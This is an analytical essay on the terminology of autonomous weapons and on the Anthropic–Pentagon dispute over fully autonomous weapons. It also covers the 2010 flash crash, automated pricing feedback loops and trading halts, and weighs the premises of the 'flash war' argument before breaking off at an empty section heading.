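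The word "lethal" can also mislead people about targets. Some writers use it to separate weapons aimed at people from weapons aimed at equipment. The University of Queensland group thinks this makes no difference to the legal analysis and confuses how autonomous a weapon is with how deadly it is. The distinction between people and equipment does matter for policy, since the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. But "lethal" expresses it poorly, because a missile that destroys a tank usually kills the crew.

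The GGE could not easily drop "lethal" because the word was in its own title. At its session in September 2025, some delegations defended the word, and the chair, Robert in den Bosch, tried to reduce its importance. Reaching Critical Will quotes a proposed sentence that would keep a system in the category even if it could be used without "loss of life". The December draft expanded this sentence to mention damaging objects and causing injury. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that when in den Bosch presented the changes to observers in January, he said his team had also removed a passage defining "lethal" and replaced "death" with "loss of life". At that point the main sentence did not require a weapon to be able to kill anyone, and lethality appeared only in the name and in the sentence meant to limit its effect.

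The adopted text restored the requirement that the weapon be lethal. As Sari quotes it at EJIL: Talk!, the system must be capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Because the system only has to be capable of killing, this excludes few explosive weapons. A Harpy qualifies even if the radar it hits is unattended. The text probably does exclude devices that only jam radios and weapons that can injure people but not kill them, although the Pentagon's definition could include both. Excluding weapons that injure is harder to defend, because someone maimed by a machine that no person aimed has much the same complaint as the family of someone it killed.

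The best defence of "lethal" is that it marks a difference people care about. In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026, *Beyond Killer Robots*) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. They asked about six military uses of AI, lethal and non-lethal, in which the machine had a small, medium or large role. Support was consistently lower for the lethal uses, and in every country it was lowest for fully autonomous lethal force. This is a good reason for stricter rules on weapons that kill, but a weaker reason for leaving non-lethal weapons out of the category, since negotiators can write different rules for different weapons within it.

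### "Fully", and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Defense Science Board wrote that no machine is fully autonomous, just as no soldier or sailor is, and Bradshaw and colleagues quote the passage with approval. The University of Queensland group agrees. At a minimum, people decide when, where and why to activate a weapon.

The word "fully" also makes it easy to shift between meanings of "autonomous" without noticing. Wyatt presents the Pentagon's definition as a definition of "fully autonomous" weapons, though it does not contain the word "fully". He also writes that no country has publicly acknowledged deploying a fully autonomous weapon. He excludes the Super aEgis II, a sentry gun that can operate without human supervision, by distinguishing "truly" autonomous weapons from highly automated ones, a distinction that does not appear in the Pentagon's definition.

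The same adjective was part of a much larger dispute this year between the AI company Anthropic and the US military, which had been using its Claude models for work such as intelligence analysis. Anthropic's chief executive described the dispute in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), published on 26 February. ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) Anthropic wanted its contract to keep restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon would work only with companies that accepted "any lawful use", and that it had threatened to drop Anthropic, label it a supply chain risk, and invoke a law that could force it to remove the safeguards. Anthropic complained that new contract language had made "virtually no progress" on either restriction,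 according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026).

In his statement, Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as ones that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and select and engage targets automatically. He called partially autonomous weapons, "like those used today in Ukraine", vital to the defence of democracy. The Pentagon's directive does not use this pair of terms, and its category of autonomous weapon systems includes weapons supervised by an operator.

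| Attack | Under the Pentagon's directive | In Anthropic's terms |
|---|---|---|
| An operator picks a vehicle, and a drone steers itself into it | Semi-autonomous | Partially autonomous, presumably |
| A ship's gun picks and fires at missiles while the crew can stop it | Autonomous (operator-supervised) | Unclear, since the crew is not "entirely" out of the loop |
| A drone picks and attacks vehicles, and nobody can stop it | Autonomous | Fully autonomous |

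The gun is the case that could cause a misunderstanding. If "fully" means that nobody can step in, Anthropic's restriction would not cover supervised missile defence. But an official who took "fully autonomous weapons" to mean the directive's whole category would conclude that the company was refusing to help defend ships. Anthropic's wording was also imprecise about drones. Ukrainian forces have used drones that killed soldiers whom no person had selected, as in the attack near Bakhmut, so some of the weapons "used today in Ukraine" seem to fit its definition of fully autonomous.

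Still, better definitions would probably not have prevented the dispute. US policy does not forbid autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" would presumably include them under either name. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether a supplier may set limits that the law does not. Anthropic did not object to such weapons in principle. Amodei wrote that they might prove critical to national defence but that today's frontier AI was not reliable enough to power them, and that the Pentagon had turned down an offer of joint research on reliability. Horowitz and Kahn doubt that such use was imminent. AI that runs on board a weapon needs a narrow, well-defined job, and they think it is not yet clear what a large language model would add.

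The courts have since disagreed. In late August a federal judge found the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic unlawful, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). In September a federal appeals court upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

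### "Killer robots"

Campaigners chose "killer robots" as a name that journalists would print. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who studies such campaigns, wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva that the name seems to have affected media coverage. The campaign does not depend on the phrase when it talks to governments. Its August 2026 paper for states refers to "autonomous weapons systems" (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

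Chatila and Tessier object that "killer" implies an intention to kill and perhaps even consciousness, and point out that nobody speaks of "killer missiles". The University of Queensland group calls "killer robots" inaccurate because autonomous technology has uses other than killing and some of the weapons are not properly robots. The group also suspects that the phrase is meant to favour one regulatory outcome. A lawyer writing in Forbes in 2013 accused Human Rights Watch of scare tactics. A reader of Carpenter's blog had the opposite worry, that a comic-book name would make the subject easy to laugh off.

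In *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons*, Carpenter (2013) used a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans to test whether the name frightens people. The survey asked half of them about "robotic weapons" and the other half about "lethal robots". A second question described either "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons" or "the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". The wording made almost no difference. Overall, 55% opposed the trend towards such weapons and 26% favoured it, while 53% supported the campaign and 19% opposed it. Carpenter concluded that people are afraid of the weapons, not the label.

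That goes a little further than the data. The survey's margin of error was 3.6 percentage points for the full sample and about 7 for a comparison between two halves, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. Both groups had also just read that the weapons would make "targeting and firing decisions without a human in the loop". After that description, swapping two words may not matter much. The name could matter more in a headline, where it may be all that people read. But the survey counts against the strong claim that campaigners created public hostility by choosing a frightening name.

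Jungherr and colleagues found that people who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were less supportive of fully autonomous lethal force, but not of military AI in general. The best predictor of support across all six uses was whether people thought AI was beneficial. Campaigners who use the name "killer robots" can therefore count on public unease about fully autonomous lethal force, but probably not about software that recommends targets to an analyst.

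### What the alternatives would cost

The University of Queensland group prefers the term "autonomous weapon system", which leaves out "lethal" and "fully". The term is short and close to the Pentagon's usage, but it keeps "autonomous", the word that suggests an agent. The group defines it as covering weapons that select and engage targets "with some significant degree of autonomy", which is circular and leaves readers to decide how much autonomy is significant.

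The title of the Pentagon's directive, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", avoids calling the weapon itself autonomous. This fits the Defense Science Board's view that designers should consider how people and machines work together rather than treat autonomy as a property of the vehicle alone. But the phrase does not name a kind of weapon that states could ban or declare how many of they own. They can hardly ban autonomy in weapons, since an autopilot is an example of it.

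Chatila and Tessier prefer to ask which functions people have handed to software, and within what limits. They set aside navigation, which has long been automatic without causing much concern, and concentrate on identifying and engaging targets. "Weapons with automated functions" sounds less like a description of a person, but it also describes nearly every modern missile. Specifying that the functions are selecting and engaging targets without further human intervention only repeats the standard definition. Switzerland's proposal at the 2017 talks had a similar problem. DIIS reports that it covered weapons that carry out tasks governed by humanitarian law "in partial or full replacement of a human", and the word "partial" could bring in a homing missile.

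Another option is to define the weapons by the human control they lack. Wyatt quotes a definition by the campaign group Reaching Critical Will, under which killer robots "operate without meaningful human control". This focuses on people, as critics of "autonomous" want, although the same definition also describes the weapon as taking decisions. But people who disagree about which control is meaningful will also disagree about which weapons count. Christof Heyns, for instance, thought that a police weapon would remain under meaningful control if a person had authorised the particular target and use of force, even if the weapon acted later. Someone who thinks control includes the power to call off the attack might not accept that.

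A definition of this kind also makes the name itself a judgment that a weapon is unacceptable. It excludes any weapon that people control well enough, so negotiators cannot use it to write rules for weapons they mean to permit. The ICRC (2026) wanted the GGE's draft description to be the basis for all the provisions that followed, and a definition of this kind could not serve that purpose.

"Autonomous weapon", with a stated definition and no further adjectives, seems to have the fewest drawbacks. Writers can address much of the remaining problem by making clear who acted, as in "The brigade launched drones that selected their own targets" rather than "the drones decided to attack".

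## What happened in the flash crash of 6 May 2010

Writers who fear a "flash war" between machines took the name from the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. In the worst four and a half minutes the main stock indices fell 5 to 6%, and no news that afternoon could explain it. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down about 1,000 points. Some of that loss must have come earlier in the day, because a 6% fall in an index near 11,000 is only 660 points, though people often assign the whole loss to those few minutes.

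Two US regulators investigated the crash: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. Most later research starts from their joint report of 30 September 2010, which is part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

### Thirty-six minutes on a Thursday

Investors were already worried about European government debt, prices had been falling for hours, and there were fewer offers to buy than usual.

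At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company owned shares and was protecting itself against a fall in their price. Researchers later identified the company as Waddell & Reed.

The company used a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the number traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. According to the joint report, the same company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that did consider price and time.

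At first there were enough buyers. Some were long-term investors, and others were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs place orders within "tiny fractions of a second" (Congressional Research Service, *High-Frequency Trading*, 2014). A third group bought E-minis while selling the underlying shares, or a fund that tracks them, to profit from the price difference. Their sales spread the selling pressure from the Chicago futures market to the stock market.

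High-frequency traders don't want to hold much for long, so they soon began selling what they had bought. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading in the E-mini, but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. They were mostly passing the same contracts among themselves, which the joint report compared to a game of hot potato.

By 2:45:28 the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The fund company's program had sold about 35,000. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It triggers when a chain of waiting orders would otherwise push the price more than six index points. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause. Trading reopened with an auction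 at 2:45:33, and the price steadied and began to rise. It kept rising while the program sold its other 40,000 contracts.

Many individual shares went on falling. Trading firms had set their systems to pause when prices moved too far, and their staff then had to decide whether to resume. Some firms withdrew altogether. The falling prices also triggered small investors' standing orders to sell if a share dropped below a certain level. With the real buyers gone, some of these orders were filled at "stub quotes", placeholder prices at which nobody expected to trade. Accenture, a consulting company, went from about $40 a share to one cent and was back above $39 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its price before the plunge.

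### The dispute over the cause

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), is the fullest study of the high-frequency traders. It uses records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, covering more than 15,000 accounts, and classes the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders. Its main finding is that these traders' pattern of buying and selling did not change when prices collapsed. People usually summarise the result as showing that the traders did not start the crash but made it worse, which is a less cautious claim than the published paper makes.

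These firms never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not absorb an order to sell 75,000. The price fell further as they sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause. Over a few seconds they tended to buy as prices rose and sell as prices fell, as they had on the three previous days. If they made the crash worse, they did so by following their normal strategies, without any malfunction.

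Kyle (2014), one of the co-authors, had made a stronger case against high-frequency traders in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*. Kyle argued that they first dampened the fall and later worsened it, partly by speeding up the fund company's program. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute, for example, the program's sales target for the next minute is 900. If high-frequency traders pass another 10,000 back and forth, the volume doubles and the target rises to 1,800, although no new investor wants to buy. The program treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, but that sign was unreliable that afternoon.

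In 2010 an analyst quoted in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* concluded from the joint report that "there was no market manipulation". Less than five years later, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, with "spoofing", which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. He pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and admitted making at least $12.8 million from the scheme between 2009 and 2014, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

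Sarao was deceiving the market that day. His program kept several very large sell orders just far enough above the market price that nobody would accept them. It ran for more than four hours and changed the orders over 81,000 times. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), these orders made up 20 to 29% of all the sell orders on display. But the criminal complaint, reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, alleged only that he had contributed to an imbalance that was one of several causes of the crash.

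Even that may overstate Sarao's role. His program cancelled its orders at 2:40, about a minute before the steepest part of the fall, so they could have contributed only by driving buyers away beforehand. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined both orders and completed trades, millisecond by millisecond, and found little or no relationship between sell orders that far from the market price and later price movements. They thought it "highly unlikely" that Sarao caused the crash, and that the large sale in an already stressed market was enough to explain it. They conceded that nobody can rule out that some firm's program withdrew in response to those distant orders.

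In a third article, *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen suggest that the link between the futures and stock markets broke. If the traders who buy futures and sell shares stop doing so, a large seller of futures in Chicago has to rely on buyers there. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive, and Yueshen wrote in INSEAD Knowledge that the true cause is still not understood.

On any of these accounts, human decisions contributed to the crash, contrary to the common claim that algorithms alone caused it. People at the fund company decided to sell $4.1 billion of futures on a bad day and chose a program with no price limit, and people at other firms decided whether to return to the market. The programs also mattered a great deal. The company's earlier sale suggests that a slower method would have given buyers hours to respond.

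### Loop gain and the $23 million book

A much simpler case shows how two programs can drive each other's prices to an absurd level. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found two sellers on Amazon asking more than a million dollars each for new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. He watched the prices for days and worked out the rules behind them, as he recounts in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

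Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook, apparently to be slightly cheaper. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook needed a margin because it did not own the book and would have had to buy profnath's copy to fill an order.

Each full round therefore multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. Starting from the lowest price that Eisen first saw, $1,730,045.91, the two rules give these figures:

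| Round | profnath's price | bordeebook's price |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $1,730,000 | $2,198,000 |
| 1 | $2,194,000 | $2,788,000 |
| 2 | $2,783,000 | $3,537,000 |
| 3 | $3,531,000 | $4,486,000 |
| 10 | $18,652,000 | $23,699,000 |

The rules predict the prices almost exactly. Eisen recorded a bordeebook price of $3,536,675.57, within two dollars of the figure calculated for the second round, and a peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook's dropped to $134.97. The same rules would bring bordeebook's price back to $23 million in only about 51 rounds.

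The figure of 1.268 is the loop gain, the factor by which an action is multiplied after each side has responded once. The exchange grows if the loop gain is above 1 and dies down if it is below 1. With a loop gain of 0.8, a price of $100 would fall to $80, then $64, and to about $11 after ten rounds.

The loop gain depends on both programs. Profnath's rule could never have raised the price alone, because it always set a price just below the rival's. Bordeebook's rule would have been harmless against a seller with a fixed price, or against one that undercut it by 22%, since 0.78 × 1.270589 is about 0.99. Someone who tested either program alone could easily have missed the problem.

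No single loop gain describes the flash crash, because thousands of traders were involved and each sale had a larger effect as buyers left. An order that barely moves the price when there are many buyers can move it a long way when there are few. A market's loop gain can therefore rise above 1 during an afternoon without anyone changing a program.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large US broker, lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its own software. The loss could grow without any rival program reacting, so it was a different kind of failure from the flash crash, although people often mention the two together.

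The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In late July 2012 the firm installed new code that reused the old function's on-switch, but a technician failed to copy the code to one of eight servers. When customers' orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, while the eighth started the old function. That function originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere without retesting the function, so in 2012 the function kept trading after orders were complete.

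The server turned 212 small orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by over 10%.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function by name, but nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw the unwanted shares piling up as soon as trading began, but the monitoring screen wasn't connected to the system that sent the orders. The SEC found that Knight had broken a rule, adopted in November 2010, six months after the flash crash, that required brokers to have controls that would block mistaken orders.

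### Trading halts since 2010

In May 2010 the US stock market already had a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically pauses trading when prices cross a set limit. The Dow fell by slightly less than the 10% needed to trigger it. After 2:30 p.m., even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading.

The New York Stock Exchange could also slow trading in a single share, but other exchanges did not have to follow. It slowed trading in Accenture at 2:46:10. According to CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, brokers' systems sent orders elsewhere, and less than two minutes later the share price reached one cent. In its response to the joint report, CME Group (2010) called for uniform price limits across all the markets for shares and share futures.

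In June 2010 regulators introduced a trial rule that paused trading in a large company's shares on every exchange for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. Later that year they banned stub quotes. Two broader systems took effect as trials in April 2013, and the SEC later made both permanent.

The first, called limit up-limit down, covers individual shares and funds. It sets a band around the average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies and 10% for most others, and forbids trades outside it. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses everywhere for five minutes. A share that had been trading at $40 could not suddenly sell for one cent, because a 5% band would forbid trades below $38.

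The second covers the whole market. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, all share trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13%, and at 20% it ends for the day. The two smaller limits do not apply in the last 35 minutes of normal trading.

The single-share system worked poorly on 24 August 2015. The E-mini had already fallen by its 5% limit before the stock market opened, and trading in it paused from 9:25 to 9:30, according to the SEC findings reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds that day. The bands prevented one-cent trades, but the pauses removed information that buyers needed. Dealers struggled to value funds that held the paused shares, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

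The market-wide halt worked better in March 2020, when fear of the pandemic drove the index down to the 7% limit on four days. Each time, trading resumed after 15 minutes without a collapse like that of 2010. The index still closed below the level that triggered the halt on three of those days. This does not mean the rule failed, because it is meant to give people time to think and cannot stop prices from falling on bad news.

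A badly chosen limit can make a fall worse, because traders hurry to sell before trading stops. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. It closed the market on two of its first four days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading. Regulators then suspended it.

It is also uncertain whether the five-second pause ended the flash crash. The timing suggests that it did, and the pause gave buyers a chance to place orders. But Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in the main S&P 500 fund had been reaching the market later and later since the crash began. Shortly after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds and the system started to label these reports as late. Prices recovered from then on. Traders may have come back because they could trust the data again. Aldrich and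 colleagues called this idea preliminary and left open whether the pause had itself helped to correct the data.

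## The flash war argument, premise by premise

The fear of a "flash war" is that opposing weapons could react to one another as trading programs did in May 2010, and turn a small incident into a battle, or even a war, before anyone can step in. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* (2015) used the term for the worst outcome if many autonomous systems malfunctioned together. Over the next four years, a few researchers developed the comparison with trading programs into an argument.

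### How the argument developed

Most of the mechanism comes from Paul Scharre's 2016 CNAS report, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. Scharre borrowed the idea of a "tightly coupled" system from Charles Perrow, who studied industrial accidents. In such a system, one failure leads to the next with too little slack for people to respond. Everyone involved in a nuclear power plant wants it to run safely, but Scharre pointed out that militaries face opponents who hide their own software and try to trick the other side's, and that war has no arbiter to call "time out".

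*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) extended the argument from battlefield accidents to relations between states. It describes a hypothetical severe political crisis in which two countries have deployed swarms of armed drones close to each other. The software has a fraction of a second to respond to signs of an attack by evading or striking back. Sun glint that looks like a rocket flame, a sudden movement or a simple malfunction could then start an exchange that turns the crisis into a war. The paper cites the flash crash and the $23.7 million biology book to show that programs already interact in this way.

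Scharre gave the best-known version of the fear in a 2018 talk on his book *Army of None*, describing "autonomous war machines interacting at machine speed" with no referee. In *When Speed Kills* (2019), Horowitz traced the danger to the weapons' greater speed and the loss of human control over choices in battle. He added that nobody yet knows how capable these weapons will be, and that their programming is opaque. Later works such as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeat the analogy with little change.

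Put together, these texts rest on five premises:

1. Rivals will field systems that respond to each other without waiting for people.
2. Neither side can foresee how its system will interact with the other's, because each hides its software.
3. Some responses will exceed the provocation.
4. The exchange will outrun human intervention.
5. No common authority can halt it.

### Will commanders let machines respond?

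Altmann and Sauer argue that militaries will want drones that act without waiting for a person's command, because a drone that waits will lose to one that doesn't. They quote Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2016 that the United States would delegate authority to machines only where events move faster than people can react, as in cyber warfare. But Work conceded that a rival more willing to delegate might force the United States to reconsider. Jamming is another reason to want autonomy, because a drone that has lost contact with its operator can act only on its own.

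Commanders, however, dislike giving up control, and some of the best evidence comes from Scharre. The US Navy built the X-47B, a drone that could land itself on an aircraft carrier, as a step towards a stealthy combat drone. It then shelved the project in favour of a robotic tanker because, in Scharre's account, navy pilots did not want a combat drone. In the 1980s the navy also had a missile that could search for Soviet ships by itself, but withdrew it in the 1990s. People familiar with the weapon told Scharre that a ship carried only a few, and asked why anyone would fire one without knowing where the enemy was.

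In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) similarly argues, mainly about nuclear weapons, that militaries want systems that work and that leaders avoid limiting their own choices about escalation. Speed may not even appeal to them, since a country fighting at machine speed can lose faster as well as win faster, as Horowitz observes in NTI's *Risky Business*.

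Scharre accepts that his examples describe the United States and that other countries may behave differently. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that human pilots still fly most of the drones in the Russia-Ukraine war, but it identifies jamming and technological rivalry as pressures towards autonomy. Some drones there, like those in the attack near Bakhmut, already pick their own targets.

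Militaries could also reach this point in small steps. The US Navy's Sea Hunter, a $20 million ship, can follow submarines without a crew. If an enemy jams its radio link and tries to board it, the ship can defend itself only if someone has authorised that in advance. An officer who would never approve an autonomous attack might well approve autonomous self-defence, and two ships with that permission could start an exchange of fire. However, Altmann and Sauer say their mechanism would not operate against an opponent without autonomous weapons, so the argument applies only to fairly well-matched rivals.

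Jon Lindsay raises a more basic doubt in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), which is that militaries may be unable to build the systems people fear. Lindsay argues that commercial AI works because institutions support it. Companies share technical standards, collect large amounts of data, obey enforceable rules and can usually agree on what counts as success. The flash crash happened under such conditions, since the programs traded standard contracts on exchanges whose rules bound them all. War offers much less of this support because each war is different, the enemy deliberately changes its methods, and governments disagree even with their own generals about what they want.

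Lindsay revives the objections of David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an advisory panel on President Reagan's missile defence programme. Parnas thought that nobody could write reliable software for a battle against unknown weapons and decoys, because nobody could test it realistically beforehand. Programmers had repaired faulty software in the field during ordinary wars, but a missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave them no time to do so.

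This is a good reason to doubt that software will ever run a war as it runs a market, but less reason to dismiss a flash war, which requires only that machines perform narrow tasks such as detecting a launch and firing back. Lindsay agrees that automation can work where a problem is stable and well defined, and that armies already use loitering munitions and automated sensors. Software that works badly is not reassuring either, because a government that deployed a system like the one Parnas criticised, under pressure from a rival, would have more reason to fear an unexpected exchange of fire.

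### Secret software and observable behaviour

Trading firms keep their programs secret to protect their profits. Militaries have an even stronger reason for secrecy, because an enemy that can predict a weapon's behaviour can exploit it. Altmann and Sauer conclude that nobody can test in advance what will happen when two hostile swarms meet. The digital rights group EFF (2018) went further and called the interactions between military AI systems "impossible to model".

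But people can learn how a program behaves without seeing its code. Michael Eisen worked out both booksellers' rules by watching their prices. Militaries can watch each other's patrols and exercises and stage mock battles. Scharre saw researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School in California preparing a mock battle between swarms of ten small drones.

These methods have limits. Eisen could look at days of prices that followed the same two rules, but a military may not see its rival's wartime settings until war begins, and the rival can change them overnight. A mock battle only shows how one side's software performs against that side's guess about the enemy.

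The premise is therefore plausible, but it doesn't show that an exchange would escalate, because an exchange that nobody can foresee might also die down. Escalation requires the loop gain, the factor by which an action grows once each side has responded, to be above 1, and not knowing the gain is no evidence that it is.

### Responses designed for restraint

Engineers could try to keep the loop gain below 1. Scharre describes a possible rule under which uncrewed vehicles that have lost contact with their operators would attack only targets that people had already approved, but could use "limited, proportional lethal force" to defend themselves. Machines might even be better at such restraint than soldiers. Altmann and Sauer report that some supporters of these weapons think a machine can delay returning fire because it has no instinct for self-preservation.

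Many existing defences could not sustain an exchange of fire. A Phalanx gun shoots at an approaching missile, not at the ship that launched it, so the other side's machines have little to respond to. A loop of retaliation requires weapons that strike back at the attacker, and some advanced systems already do this by automatically targeting the source of incoming fire.

One side's restraint is not enough to prevent escalation, because the loop gain is the product of both sides' responses. Suppose one side fires an average of 0.9 shots for each shot it receives, and the other fires 1.41. The loop gain is 0.9 × 1.41, or about 1.27, so the exchange grows even though the first side fires less than it receives. The loop gain would also be about 1.27 if both sides overreacted slightly, with responses of 1.2 and 1.06 shots. A commander might choose a setting slightly above 1 because some shots miss.

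Fear could make the response much stronger. Altmann and Sauer describe a "use-them-or-lose-them situation", in which a swarm that waits may not survive long enough to respond, so its owners have a reason to make it strike early and hard. Political leaders may also want a harsh setting to look tough. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which leaders do this during negotiations by tightening the rules in their border drones, until one automated response crosses a boundary that triggers another.

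These are reasons to think the loop gain could exceed 1, but none of these sources estimates it for actual weapons. This premise has the least evidence of the five, and the argument fails without it.

### One-second rounds and twenty-minute rounds

Near the end of his 2018 talk, Scharre himself said that a flash war between physical machines was "probably not that plausible", because they would probably fight at speeds people could begin to react to. He was more worried about cyberspace, where programs can interact within milliseconds.

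A simple calculation shows how much depends on speed. Its assumptions are illustrative and do not describe any actual weapon:

- The loop gain is 1.27, about the same as for the two booksellers, and stays constant.
- One side begins by firing a single shot.
- In each round, both sides respond once.
- People can halt the weapons after one minute.

After *n* rounds, the side that began is firing 1.27ⁿ shots per round. Fractions of a shot are averages.

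| | One-second rounds | Twenty-minute rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds completed before people act | 60 | None |
| Shots in the latest round, with unlimited ammunition | About 1.7 million | Still the original 1 |
| Time until the exchange is eleven times its original size | 10 seconds | 3 hours 20 minutes |

Nobody has 1.7 million drones to fire in a second, so the exchange would end much earlier, when one side ran out. If the side that started it has 500 drones, it runs out in the twentieth round. The supply of drones therefore limits the size of the battle, but in this case only once that side has fired all of them, 40 seconds before anyone could intervene.

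Speed is harmless if the loop gain is low enough. With a loop gain of 0.9 and one-second rounds, the side that started would fire only about ten shots in total.

How long a round lasts depends partly on distance. The Harpy drone has a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, or about 50 metres a second. Each round includes a flight in each direction, so a round could last one second only if the two sides were about 25 metres apart. At 500 metres, a round would take nearly 20 seconds, and the exchange would only double in the first minute. At about 30 kilometres, it would take twenty minutes. If both sides wait until they are hit before responding, Scharre's doubts look justified for almost anything that flies at the speed of a drone.

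In the scenario that Altmann and Sauer describe, however, the software responds to signs of an attack, which could include the launch itself, so it may fire back before any drone arrives. The length of a round then depends on how fast each side can detect a launch and fire, not on the distance between them. Two batteries 30 kilometres apart could empty their launchers within a minute, by which time the first drone would have flown only about three kilometres. The remaining flight time would help only if operators could call the drones back or destroy them in the air.

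A weapon that takes a long time to reach its target and cannot be recalled can make a war harder to end. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, discuss Status-6, a nuclear-armed torpedo that Russia was developing. It would take about 41 hours to travel from the Denmark Strait to New York. If Russia could not recall it, Russian leaders might be negotiating peace while a nuclear weapon was still on its way.

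People may also need more than a minute to work out what is happening. Scharre cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the main failures took place within 13 seconds. Operators needed eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed, and two hours and twenty minutes to discover that another was stuck open. If people needed an hour to halt an exchange, it would have time to double even if each round took twenty minutes.

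Cyber operations appear most exposed to a flash war, since an attack has almost no travel time and a program, unlike a missile, can be used again. In a contest held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, machines searched software for flaws, repaired their own networks and attacked their opponents' networks without human help. The next most exposed are swarms of short-range drones, and ships or missile batteries that face each other at close range and fire on warning. People have the best chance of intervening when the two sides are far apart, respond only to actual hits and can recall what they have launched.

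### Stopping without a referee

An exchange can pause trading for everyone, and regulators can punish a firm that breaks the rules. *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), another Scharre article, published in Foreign Policy, treats the lack of any such authority in war as the central difference between a market and a battlefield. That two warring states have no authority over them is hard to dispute.

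Even without a referee, though, each government can order its own forces to cease fire after the first exchange, and it may have little reason to continue if the losses are mostly drones. Lindsay notes that enemies often accept some common limits and that they coordinated even in the world wars. During the Cold War, both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack, and people checked them and held back. Altmann and Sauer attribute this partly to time, since missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers hours, and partly to safeguards such as the hotline between Moscow and Washington.

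A government that halts its swarm while the other side is still fighting may lose what remains of it, so each side has a reason to wait for the other to stop first. Talking may not help. As Scharre says of the hotline, a country that had launched an attack would hardly admit it, so the other side would learn nothing from a denial. The lack of a common authority therefore matters most while the weapons are still firing, because leaders decide what happens after the firing stops.

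### A mistake, a battle or a war

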